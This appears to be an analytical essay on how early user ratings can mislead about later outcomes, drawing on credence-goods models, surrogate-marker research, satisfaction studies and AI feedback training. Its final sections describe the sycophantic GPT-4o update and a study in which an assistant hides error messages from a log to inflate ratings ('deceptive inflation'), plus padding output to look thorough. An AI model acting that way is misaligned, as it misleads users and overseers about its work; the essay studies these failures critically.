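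Suppose that 90% of experts are competent, a visit costs 2 and the damage is 7, twice the benefit of a successful treatment. Clients still return after any result, because cheats are rare. Cheating raises visits per 100 clients from about 183 to 200, but it lowers welfare per client from 5.45 to 5.32. After paying for their visits, clients gain 1.32 on average instead of 1.80, while experts earn more. Clients of a trusted profession may therefore keep coming back even though some of its members do serious damage, so an increase in repeat visits would be a poor sign that the advice is good.

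### More rounds and shared reviews

Jelnov proves his results only for two rounds and one client. He expects that over a longer period, a client would notice that competent experts succeed about 90% of the time, so incompetent experts would have to imitate that record by cheating in only some rounds.

In his example, competent experts have only a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. If incompetent experts always cheat and the damage stays hidden, a client who has seen ten straight successes should be only 19% confident that his expert is competent. To avoid suspicion, an incompetent expert could cheat in about 88% of rounds and be honest in the rest, which would give her the same 90% success rate as a competent expert. The client would then learn nothing from her record, however long it was.

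Cheating that looks beneficial over two rounds can also become harmful in a longer relationship. Suppose the hidden damage of 0.7 recurs in every round after the first, as it might with a poison that builds up in the body. By the fourth round, a client whose expert always cheats has gained 1.4 in total, while a client with an honest but incompetent expert has gained 2.1 on average. But if the damage becomes visible while the client still has visits left, he can leave, which Jelnov's client never can.

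Shared reviews help clients learn faster, but not necessarily better. If clients post their first-round results and incompetent experts always cheat, 20 good reviews out of 20 should lower a newcomer's confidence that the expert is competent to about 7.5%. A single bad review would prove competence, so incompetent experts would have reason to let some clients see a failure. By cheating about 88% of clients, they could match the average rating of competent experts, and more reviews of the same kind would not separate the two groups.

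Doubt about ratings can also discourage trade. *Harvesting Ratings* describes a market in which sellers "harvest" good ratings so heavily that the ratings lose much of their meaning. Buyers become reluctant to try even well-rated newcomers, which also keeps out good sellers who have no other way to prove their quality. Jelnov's clients don't face this problem because they can treat failure as proof of competence.

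### Clients who do not suspect cheating

Everything so far assumes that clients know how incompetent experts behave. A client who believes all experts are honest will use the wrong rows of the table. After a success, he is 80% confident in his expert, when 37.5% would be correct. He thinks a second visit is worth 2.63, but on average it is worth 0.74. At a price of 1.20, he expects to gain 1.43 by returning but loses 0.46 on average.

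At the original price of 0.73, this client also misinterprets failure. If every incompetent expert cheats, only competent experts fail, yet after a failure he concludes that his expert is probably incompetent. He therefore leaves competent experts who were unlucky and returns to every expert who cheated. Cheating now benefits incompetent experts because it raises their chance of a second visit from 15% to 100%.

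Clients' suspicion also limits the damage experts can do. Jelnov's clients stay away once the expected damage is too great, but unsuspecting clients return however harmful the treatment is, because they don't know it can harm them. With damage of 10, average welfare would be −1.5, compared with 2.76 if incompetent experts were honest. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice are probably more like the unsuspecting clients than Jelnov's.

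### What feedback leaves out

Three related models change what clients learn from one another or how long a bad product can look good. *Partial credence goods on review platforms* (Gradwohl and Jelnov, 2024) studies a platform that records treatments but not the occasions when an expert advised against treatment. This gap is realistic, since a surgeon who operates can get a review from a patient who feels better, while one who correctly sends a patient home may leave no record on the platform.

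In Gradwohl and Jelnov's model, clients may later receive an imperfect signal of whether the treatment was necessary. If they learn only that the treatment took place, the market breaks down. Imperfect signals can be enough to sustain trade, and Gradwohl and Jelnov derive the exact condition the signals must meet for trade to be possible, and for it to be efficient.

More complete feedback can create a different problem. *Credence goods, consumer feedback and (in)efficiency* (Ayouni and Lanzi, 2024) models clients who visit a single expert one after another and report which treatment they received and whether it solved their problem. The expert's diagnosis sometimes fails to show whether a problem is minor or major. Later clients use the reports to judge how informative her diagnoses are and decide whether to visit her. In the model, this feedback leads the expert to give the expensive treatment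 when a diagnosis fails, even if a major problem is unlikely, which she would not do without feedback.

The likely reason is that a cheap treatment can visibly fail, which reveals that the expert did not know what was wrong. In the laboratory game from the previous section, a cure is worth 10 points and the two treatments cost 2 and 6. If one client in five has a major problem and the expert can't tell which, giving everyone the cheap treatment yields an average gain of 6 points. Giving everyone the expensive one yields only 4, but every client reports a cure. An expert who worries about her reputation may accept the 2-point loss or pass it on to clients through the price.

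An AI adviser could face similar pressure without selling anything. If users give it a lower rating for every visible failure, it may recommend a specialist or a series of tests more often than necessary. That would be safer for someone planning to eat bromide, but costly for most people with a headache.

### How long the appeal lasts

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when an online platform knows which products are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are. Gloss can come from an attractive appearance, exaggerated benefits or hidden and delayed drawbacks. In the model, every glossy product is low quality, and users receive no bad news about a product while its gloss lasts.

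How soon the harm becomes apparent depends on how long the product's initial benefit lasts and how quickly bad news arrives afterwards. Suppose bad news takes a month on average to arrive once the benefit has ended. If the benefit lasts half a month on average, the product has about a 10% chance of getting through three months without bad news. If the benefit lasts 20 months on average, the chance is about 90%.

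Users in this model understand that some products are glossy and reason correctly about what they see. Suppose they start 50% confident in a product and know that half of all low-quality products are glossy. If the gloss lasts 20 months on average, three months without bad news raises their confidence to about 68%. The platform sets its price equal to that confidence, so a user pays 0.68 for something that may be worth nothing. Users' only mistake is to overlook that the platform knows which products are glossy and chooses what to offer accordingly.

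Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with a market in which the platform knows no more than its users. If gloss is short-lived, users benefit from the platform's knowledge, because the platform recognises glossy products as bad ones that users will soon reject and tends to steer people towards something better. If gloss lasts a long time, the platform makes more money by promoting glossy products, and users end up worse off. The platform's profits rise in both cases.

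A larger range of products can increase the harm when gloss lasts a long time and users have little idea which products are good, because the platform has more chances to find a glossy product that users will accept.

Jelnov's treatment resembles an extreme case of long-lived gloss, since the client learns of the damage only after his last visit. Suspicion helps users in both models. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated any departure from the product they think best as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not exploit what it knows. But it also could not use that knowledge to help them, so even justified suspicion has a drawback when the gloss is short-lived.

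### An adviser that does not mean to deceive

Jelnov's experts cheat to keep their clients, and the platform in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues seeks profit. An AI adviser may have neither motive, but the Bayes' rule calculation depends only on how often good and bad advice seem to work. If a chatbot recommends bromide without taking into account that the user will eat it, the user's early satisfaction is just as misleading as if the chatbot had intended to harm him.

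In some subjects, bad advice could plausibly look better than good advice. A good adviser might have told the man with bromism that he didn't need to cut out chloride, which would have left him with nothing new to try and no results to be pleased with. Users may not rate advice to do nothing, just as the platform in Gradwohl and Jelnov's model doesn't record it. A user who rates advice immediately also has less information than Jelnov's client, who at least sees whether the treatment seemed to work.

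Jelnov's conclusion that failure proves competence does not apply to chatbots. It requires every incompetent adviser to avoid visible failure, but chatbots make many mistakes that users notice at once, so a bad answer is still a reason to trust the chatbot less. If failure does not prove competence, there is also no reason to expect the extra trade, which would in any case require users to reason about how an incompetent adviser would try to fool them.

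A chatbot's competence can also vary by subject, so the same system may be excellent at spreadsheets and poor at pensions. Someone whose chatbot-written formulas worked ten times in a row has good evidence that it handles formulas well, because mistakes in formulas show up immediately. If they take this as evidence about its pension advice too, they will trust that advice with little experience to support it.

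In one version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the platform doesn't know which products are glossy. This version may be the closest match to an AI company acting in good faith. The platform offers the product that users currently think is best and replaces it only when bad news arrives. An openly bad product is soon replaced, but a glossy one stays until its gloss wears off. Similarly, a company that drops advice only after complaints will remove its obvious mistakes first and may go on for years giving advice whose harm appears late, even if nobody chose to deceive users.

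## When an early rating can stand in for a later outcome

Complaints help a company find harmful advice only if users reject harmful advice more often than sound advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 pieces of advice, 2% of which will cause delayed harm. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the harmful advice and 80% of the sound advice.

| | Harmful | Sound | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
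| Thumbs-up | 180 | 7,840 | 8,020 | 2.2% |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 1,960 | 1,980 | 1.0% |
| All advice | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2.0% |

A safety team that reads 1,000 answers would find about 10 harmful ones among complaints, about 20 in a random sample, and about 22 among approved answers. But the team would need to know the approval rates for harmful and harmless advice to choose approved answers, and it can't know those rates until someone has worked out which advice was harmful.

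The overall approval rate can't be used to detect an increase in harmful advice. If the share of harmful advice doubled from 2% to 4%, approval would rise from 80.2% to 80.4%, so an A/B test would slightly favour the more harmful version.

Bayes' rule gives the general condition:

odds of harm after the rating = odds of harm before it × P(rating | harmful advice) / P(rating | sound advice)

Here a thumbs-up multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a thumbs-down halves them. By the same arithmetic, success is a bad sign in Jelnov's model when every incompetent expert cheats.

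### What a surrogate has to do

A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, because it takes years to find out whether patients live longer. A company that counts a thumbs-up as a sign of good advice is using the rating as a surrogate for what later happens to the user.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed an influential definition in 1989. As *Informed decision-making* explains, he required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* breaks this into four conditions. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the late outcome, the late outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must account for the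 treatment's whole effect on the late outcome. The requirement to account for the whole effect is the hardest to meet:

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate and W is the treatment. Once S is known, knowing W does not improve a forecast of Y.

Suppose some retirees get pension advice from a planner and others from a chatbot, and each rates the advice thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rating can stand in for their later pensions only if planner clients and chatbot users who gave the same rating end up with equally good pensions. If the chatbot's satisfied users end up poorer than the planner's satisfied clients, the rating did not capture something that affected the outcome.

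*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A surrogate can also meet it for one treatment but not another, so ratings that track the quality of human planners may not track the quality of a chatbot.

### The surrogate paradox

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) suggests a weaker requirement, that a surrogate should at least show whether a treatment helps or harms. Even this is hard to guarantee because of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

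According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Chen, Geng and Jia worked out in 2007 when a treatment can have a good effect on the surrogate but a bad effect on the outcome. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between the surrogate and the outcome does not generally rule this out. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that it can happen even when the surrogate itself improves the outcome on average.

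The simplest reason an early rating can fail to stand in for a later outcome is that advice can cause harm without affecting the rating. For example, bromide can damage someone's nerves without making the conversation that led him to take it any less satisfying.

The paradox can also arise because something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Wealthy people may be more satisfied with financial advice and also retire more comfortably, so high ratings would predict comfortable retirements. But a chatbot that earned higher ratings by being friendlier wouldn't make anyone wealthier. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring such common causes leads companies to overestimate long-term effects. A product change could increase early engagement but drive customers away in the long run.

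Averages can produce the paradox even without a bypass or a common cause. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people a budget, and the surrogate is their spare cash after a month. Ninety of them have $100 more than they would have had without the budget, and each extra dollar is worth a dollar to them later. The other ten are behind on their debts and have $100 less, and each missing dollar costs them $20 in penalties and lost credit. Average spare cash rises by $80, and everyone would benefit from having more, yet the group ends up $11,000 worse off, or $110 per person.

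*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out. Applied to ratings of advice, they are:

1. Users who give higher ratings tend to have better late outcomes.
2. The advice shifts ratings upwards, or at least not downwards, at every point on the scale.
3. Among users who give the same rating, those who got the advice do at least as well later as those who didn't.

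Within days, a developer can check the condition about shifting ratings. Delayed harm violates the condition about users with the same rating, which nobody can check without seeing late outcomes.

### Predicting late outcomes with a surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements, because a single one rarely captures everything that matters. The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment that recorded who got the treatment and their early results but ended too soon to record late outcomes. The other comes from older records, which include early results and late outcomes but not who was treated.

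The older records show how to predict the late outcome:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the surrogate index, the average late outcome of people with early results *s* and background characteristics *x*, such as age. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If treatment was random, the estimated long-term effect is:

average μ of treated people − average μ of untreated people

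Athey and colleagues use class sizes as an example. Suppose a school tries smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation, but has only maths and reading scores so far. In the simplest version of the method, the school multiplies the effect on each score by how strongly that score predicts graduation in the older records, then adds the two results.

Early results can stand in for late outcomes under three assumptions. Treated and untreated people must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early results must account for the treatment's whole effect on late outcomes, as Prentice requires. And early results must predict late outcomes in the same way in both sets of data.

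Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training programme that had tracked people in four places for nine years. They set aside the late outcomes from Riverside and predicted the programme's long-term effect there from the first six quarters of results, using the other three places as their older records. The prediction was close to the actual effect, and for employment its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate based on the late outcomes. In principle, they could have had the answer seven and a half years sooner.

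This result is impressive, but the surrogates were early employment, earnings and benefit payments. Someone's job in the second year is part of the working life that the researchers wanted to predict, whereas a thumbs-up for pension advice is not part of the pension in the same sense.

Athey and colleagues also note that nobody can test Prentice's requirement with these two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome. They propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Someone still has to wait for the long-term results for each kind of treatment before adding an index to the library.

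### When the harm bypasses the index

Suppose half the users in an experiment get advice from a new chatbot and half get the usual advice. Everyone gives a rating S, and their late outcome Y, measured in points, follows this rule:

Y = 0.5 × S − 0.3 × W

W is 1 for users of the new chatbot and 0 for everyone else. The new chatbot therefore does 0.3 points of damage that users don't notice when they give a rating.

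The older records come from people who never used the new chatbot, so they show only that each extra point of rating is associated with a later outcome 0.5 points higher. In the experiment, the new chatbot raises the average rating by 0.2, so the index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. But the chatbot also lowers the later outcome by 0.30 in ways the rating doesn't capture. Its true effect is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, a loss twice as large as the predicted gain.

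A bigger experiment would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. To offset the harm that ratings miss, the chatbot would have to raise ratings by 0.6, three times its actual effect of 0.2.

A better early measurement could help. Suppose a blood test after two weeks captures two thirds of the damage. If the developer adds it to the index, the prediction becomes 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, which is still too optimistic but correctly shows that the advice is harmful. This works only if the older records include people with bad blood tests and what happened to them, and if someone suspected that the test was worth doing.

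### The heart drugs that stopped the wrong thing

Doctors have made this mistake with the extra heartbeats that can follow a heart attack, a surrogate that seemed much more reliable than a thumbs-up. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, these beats make the heart pump less effectively and can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

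The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began testing this in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that, among patients with a recent heart attack and frequent extra beats, 755 got the drugs encainide or flecainide and 743 got a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die from an abnormal heart rhythm and 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause. The trial was too small to measure the size of the harm precisely, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval was a 60% increase in deaths.

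The drugs suppressed the extra beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that patients on the drugs had abnormal rhythms and interruptions of blood flow to the heart about as often as those on placebo, but were more likely to die from them. The drugs improved S but did greater harm in ways that didn't act through S. A second trial, of the drug moricizine, also ended early in 1992 because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

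A doctor treating these patients one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the harm. Some people die after heart attacks whatever their doctors do, so each death would have seemed to be caused by the disease. The researchers could detect the harm because they had a comparison group.

CAST became famous because its surrogate failed, so it doesn't show that surrogates usually fail. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to patients with quite different heart conditions. But doctors could measure extra heartbeats objectively during treatment and had a plausible explanation of how they caused death. A rating has neither advantage, so a thumbs-up given before the user has acted on the advice deserves less trust than extra heartbeats did.

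### Satisfied patients and mortality

Patients rate doctors much as users rate chatbots, and some researchers have compared those ratings with what later happened to the patients. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. The patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated their overall care from 0 to 10. For 36,428 of these patients, the researchers checked death records over an average of 3.9 years.

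The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). About 4% of all patients died, so this is roughly one extra death per hundred people over four years. The most satisfied patients also had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay the following year and cost about 9% more to treat. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and previous use of healthcare, among other things.

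Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients may ask for tests and drugs they don't need, be pleased when the doctor agrees, and later suffer complications. If so, more satisfied patients would be more likely to suffer delayed harm. But the study didn't assign patients to doctors at random, so the link could have other explanations. For example, sick people may depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more.

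The researchers tried to rule this out by excluding patients who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases, and the difference in the risk of death grew to 44%. The most satisfied patients also seemed healthier to begin with, since 28% described their health as excellent, compared with 16% of the least satisfied. This counts against the simplest version of the illness explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because the survey's list of eight chronic diseases didn't include cancer. A patient with a new cancer diagnosis might get a lot of attentive care, rate it highly and die two years later.

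Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, responded that the result may be spurious for several methodological reasons. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used later data from the same survey and found that among 10,157 adults, satisfaction was higher in people with better health and also in people whose care cost more. Better health should make satisfied patients live longer, but expensive care is often a sign of serious illness. Adjusting for one of these better than the other could bias the result in either direction.

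Research on hospitals gives more support for using ratings. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, cites work by Boulding and colleagues linking satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes research by Tsai and colleagues in which major surgery patients at highly rated hospitals cost Medicare $2,698 less over 30 days, mainly because they needed less care afterwards and were readmitted less often. These studies also have confounders, such as good staffing, which may improve both patients' satisfaction and their treatment.

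These results don't necessarily conflict with Fenton's. A patient leaving hospital can tell whether anyone explained how to take the new tablets, and a poor explanation could lead to readmission within weeks. The same patient is much less able to judge whether an operation was necessary. Ratings could therefore be a decent surrogate for readmission but a poor one for survival over four years. Fenton's study is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a surrogate for survival, but it is weak evidence that pleasing patients increases their risk of death.

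### Popular professors and later grades

Universities offer better evidence, because some of them assign students to teachers at random. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which does this for compulsory courses. All sections of a course have the same syllabus and exam. In mathematics, each professor marks one exam question for all students, so a lenient professor can't raise only their own class's grades. Students must also take more advanced courses in mathematics and engineering, however badly they did in the first. These rules let Carrell and West measure how each calculus professor affected grades in the calculus course and in the courses that followed.

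They then ranked the professors by effect on calculus grades, effect on later grades and student ratings. Ratings correlated at +0.36 with the effect on calculus grades and at −0.31 with the effect on later grades. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus, while students of more experienced professors did better in later courses. Carrell and West can only speculate about why. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have kept more closely to the material it covered.

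The effects are modest. A professor one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their later grades by about 0.05 standard deviations. Ratings on all six questions Carrell and West report were negatively related to later performance, but three of these relationships were only marginally significant. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers all subjects, Carrell and West make the weaker claim that ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement.

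In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed students who started in 1998, whom the university randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. Students rated their teachers in the last week or so of term, before the exam. The researchers measured teachers' effectiveness by how well their students did in later courses, after adjusting for class size, student ability and other differences between classes.

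Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective got overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the rankings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the same course got higher ratings, although at Bocconi this could partly reflect generous marking, because teachers usually marked their own students' exams. The gap between the best and worst teacher in a course was worth about 3% of the average later grade and an estimated €160 to €200 a year in starting pay.

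Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which good teachers make students work hard. Students rate the course by how they feel at the time, and the effort is unpleasant, especially for weaker students. Two other findings fit this explanation. Classes with more high-ability students gave ratings that more closely matched their teachers' effectiveness, and students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although one day's weather is unrelated to the quality of a term's teaching.

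The researchers also checked whether students who dropped out or switched classes could explain the result. Including the dropouts made little difference to their measure of effectiveness, and excluding the courses where switching seemed most common changed the estimates only slightly. Braga and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2014.

Students have usually spent weeks in a professor's class before they rate the professor, far longer than most people spend on a question to a chatbot. Even so, higher ratings went with less learning later. The same pattern may not hold for ratings of medical or financial advice, because the effort that students dislike is a large part of how they learn. The closest parallel is a homework chatbot, because a student may prefer a finished answer to a hint.

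### What online platforms have found

Technology companies have the most experience comparing short-term and long-term results, and their experience is more reassuring. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely look good in a short experiment and turn out badly in the long run, or the reverse. They suspected that published research exaggerates how often these reversals happen because they are more interesting to read about.

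Netflix researchers looked at 200 A/B tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. The short-term value of whatever a company wants in the long term is often hard to beat as a surrogate. For example, a company that wants people to watch more next year can measure how much they watch this week.

The exceptions resemble delayed harm in that early results pointed the opposite way from later ones. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed the comparison group's. Participants also named games that charge players aggressively, which can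 raise revenue at first and then drive players away.

None of these outcomes measures whether users are better off. A platform that wants people to keep watching can measure that directly, but a chatbot company can't tell whether a user made a good pension decision from whether they come back. The 95% figure is good evidence of how well two weeks of Netflix use predicts two months of it, but very little evidence of how well a thumbs-up predicts later outcomes.

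The problems that platforms have reported may apply more widely than their successes. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, methods that relied on past behaviour rather than random assignment sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong. Surrogate indices also often produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, because the calculation includes ordinary statistical error but not the risk that the assumptions are false.

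### When ratings can help

Ratings can reveal harmful advice if some of the people it harms notice early enough. In the example at the start of this section, users approved of 90% of the harmful advice. If one in nine of those approving users instead noticed a problem before rating and pressed thumbs-down, approval would fall to 80%, the same as for sound advice. Reading complaints would then turn up harmful answers at the same rate as reading a random sample. If a quarter noticed, approval would fall to 67.5%, and a team would find about 32 harmful answers in 1,000 complaints, compared with 20 in a random sample of the same size.

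Complaints can be worth reading even if only a minority of users get early symptoms, as long as those symptoms appear before the users give their ratings. This could happen with a stretching exercise that hurts a few people straight away and injures others over months, but not with bromide, because its symptoms appear after the rating.

Ratings from repeat users can help detect harms that take slightly longer to appear. Someone who asks for a new running plan every week rates the fifth plan knowing how the first four went. If the earlier plans gave them a sore knee and they make the connection, their immediate rating of the fifth plan partly reflects that harm. To detect this, the developer has to link ratings from the same user over time, which privacy rules may prevent.

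People harmed by a chatbot's advice may also stop using it. Suppose 100 people follow its running plans, 10 of them get injured, and the other 90 approve of the next plan 80% of the time. If the injured all return and press thumbs-down, approval falls from 80% to 72%. If eight of them leave without rating the next plan, approval falls only to 78%. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments already tend to include too many of the most active users. A developer that looks only at ratings from people who stay could miss most of the harm.

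For slower harms, we need evidence that ratings predict the later outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports such a check, in which researchers built an index to predict a company's revenue from customers over 18 months, then waited 18 months to compare it with actual revenue. After one month of data, the index gave estimates of the average effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Targeting customers based on one to six months of revenue alone, however, did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to compare decisions based on the index with decisions based on actual long-term revenue.

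A chatbot company could do something similar by following a sample of users until their later outcomes are known, then testing whether versions with higher ratings also led to better outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues point out that to learn an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements. An index of thumbs-up clicks, conversation length and return visits would therefore need at least three, and in practice many more. Companies also tend to stop experiments that are obviously going badly, so they have less evidence about harmful changes than about good ones.

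The company would then have to repeat the check whenever the adviser changes. One workshop participant said that a link between early and late use can break once a company tries to exploit it. People who are active on day 7 may be more likely to be active on day 60, but a company that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise day-7 activity without making people more likely to stay. Similarly, if an old chatbot got high ratings for accuracy and a new one gets them for warmth, the link between ratings and outcomes may no longer hold. A link that had held through ten version changes would be a reasonable guide to the eleventh, as long as the eleventh was the same kind of change.

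## What happens when early approval steers an AI adviser

When a developer picks a chatbot's answers by their user ratings or trains the chatbot on those ratings, the chatbot gives more of whatever raises them, and ratings that used to predict later outcomes can stop doing so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising it. If the developer only monitors the ratings, they don't affect the chatbot's advice, and their link to later outcomes stays the same.

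### Picking the best-rated answer

Suppose a chatbot writes three kinds of answers. Out of every 100, 40 are vague. Users rate these 5 out of 10 and get no later benefit. Another 58 are sound, which users rate 8 and later gain 10 points of benefit from. The last 2 are reassuring but harmful. Users rate these 10 but later lose 10 points.

If the chatbot writes one answer per question, ratings are a good guide to the later benefit. The correlation is about +0.75, because most of the variation is between vague answers and sound ones. The developer could instead have the chatbot write several answers to each question and show the user only the one that would get the highest rating.

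| Answers written per question | Average rating of the chosen answer | Chosen answers that are harmful | Average later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 2% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8% | 8.2 |
| 16 | 8.6 | 28% | 4.5 |
| 64 | 9.5 | 73% | −4.5 |

Choosing the highest-rated of four answers helps users because it removes nearly all the vague ones. After that, only a harmful answer can raise the rating further, and the more answers the chatbot writes, the more likely it is that one of them is harmful. With 16 answers per question, nearly every chosen answer is either sound and rated 8 or harmful and rated 10, so a higher rating means a worse result. The average rating rises at every step, so a developer who looked only at ratings would think the chatbot was steadily improving.

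The share of harmful answers grows only because users like those answers best, as with the approved answers in the first section. Unlike this kind of selection, training can produce answers that the original chatbot would almost never have written, and nobody has checked whether ratings predict outcomes for those answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes, including fresher training data and new ways of using the chatbot's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards OpenAI already used in training.

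Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

Before launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the favourable test results, a decision it later described as wrong.

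The released model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best-known case of approval steering a chatbot in the wrong direction, but OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the clicks from the effects of the other changes. User feedback also helped reveal the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend.

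The flattery was also easier to catch than a hidden side effect, because anyone can recognise it by reading the answer. OpenAI noticed it within days, whereas the effects of a bromide diet take much longer to appear.

In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its longer account of 2 May lists six changes. OpenAI said it would be willing to block a launch over testers' concerns even when A/B tests look good, and would offer some updates to volunteers first. It did not explain in any of the six how it would measure long-term satisfaction. A good measure would probably catch flattery that users tire of, but it would miss harm that they do not notice or do not connect with the advice.

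### Raters who see only part of what happened

Three studies from the year before the GPT-4o update examined how training on approval can go wrong. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what an AI system does.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant is supposed to install two programs on a user's computer. The user judges its work by reading a log, but the assistant can run a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

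Suppose the user would give 5 points if the assistant left the second program alone, 2 for a failure with a visible error, and 1 for a failure with a hidden one. The user sees nothing in the log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The user would therefore score the log at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points, so an assistant that fails gets 4.2 points instead of 2 by hiding the error, even though the user is worse off. Hiding the error stops raising the score only if the user thinks that at least 75% of silent logs conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues trained a small simulated assistant on a task like this, and it switched from hiding errors to reporting them at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

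*When Your AIs Deceive You* uses the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where an AI gets better feedback by making people overestimate its work. It also describes a less obvious problem, overjustification, in which the AI does worse work to prove that it did something. In the paper's example, an assistant prints a long log that the user doesn't want, because the user would otherwise suspect that it had skipped a step. An AI adviser could similarly bury a simple answer under pages of explanation to look thorough.

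Their central theorem says that if training on partial views produces an AI that looks best to raters but isn't truly best, and the truly best AI doesn't look best, then the first must be guilty of deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose the best adviser is worth 8 points but looks worth 7, while the adviser that training selects is worth 6 but looks worth 9. Apparent value minus true value is then −1 for the best adviser and +3 for the selected one. For this difference to rise, people must overestimate the selected adviser more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

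The theorem should apply to delayed harm as well as hidden errors, because users can't see a later consequence any more than they can see a missing error message. But it doesn't show how often training will select the wrong adviser or how much harm that adviser will do.

One solution would be to account for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues find no gap between apparent and true value in an unrealistic ideal case, where raters know exactly how the AI behaves and reason perfectly about the consequences. Jelnov's suspicious clients come close to this ideal, but most chatbot users don't.

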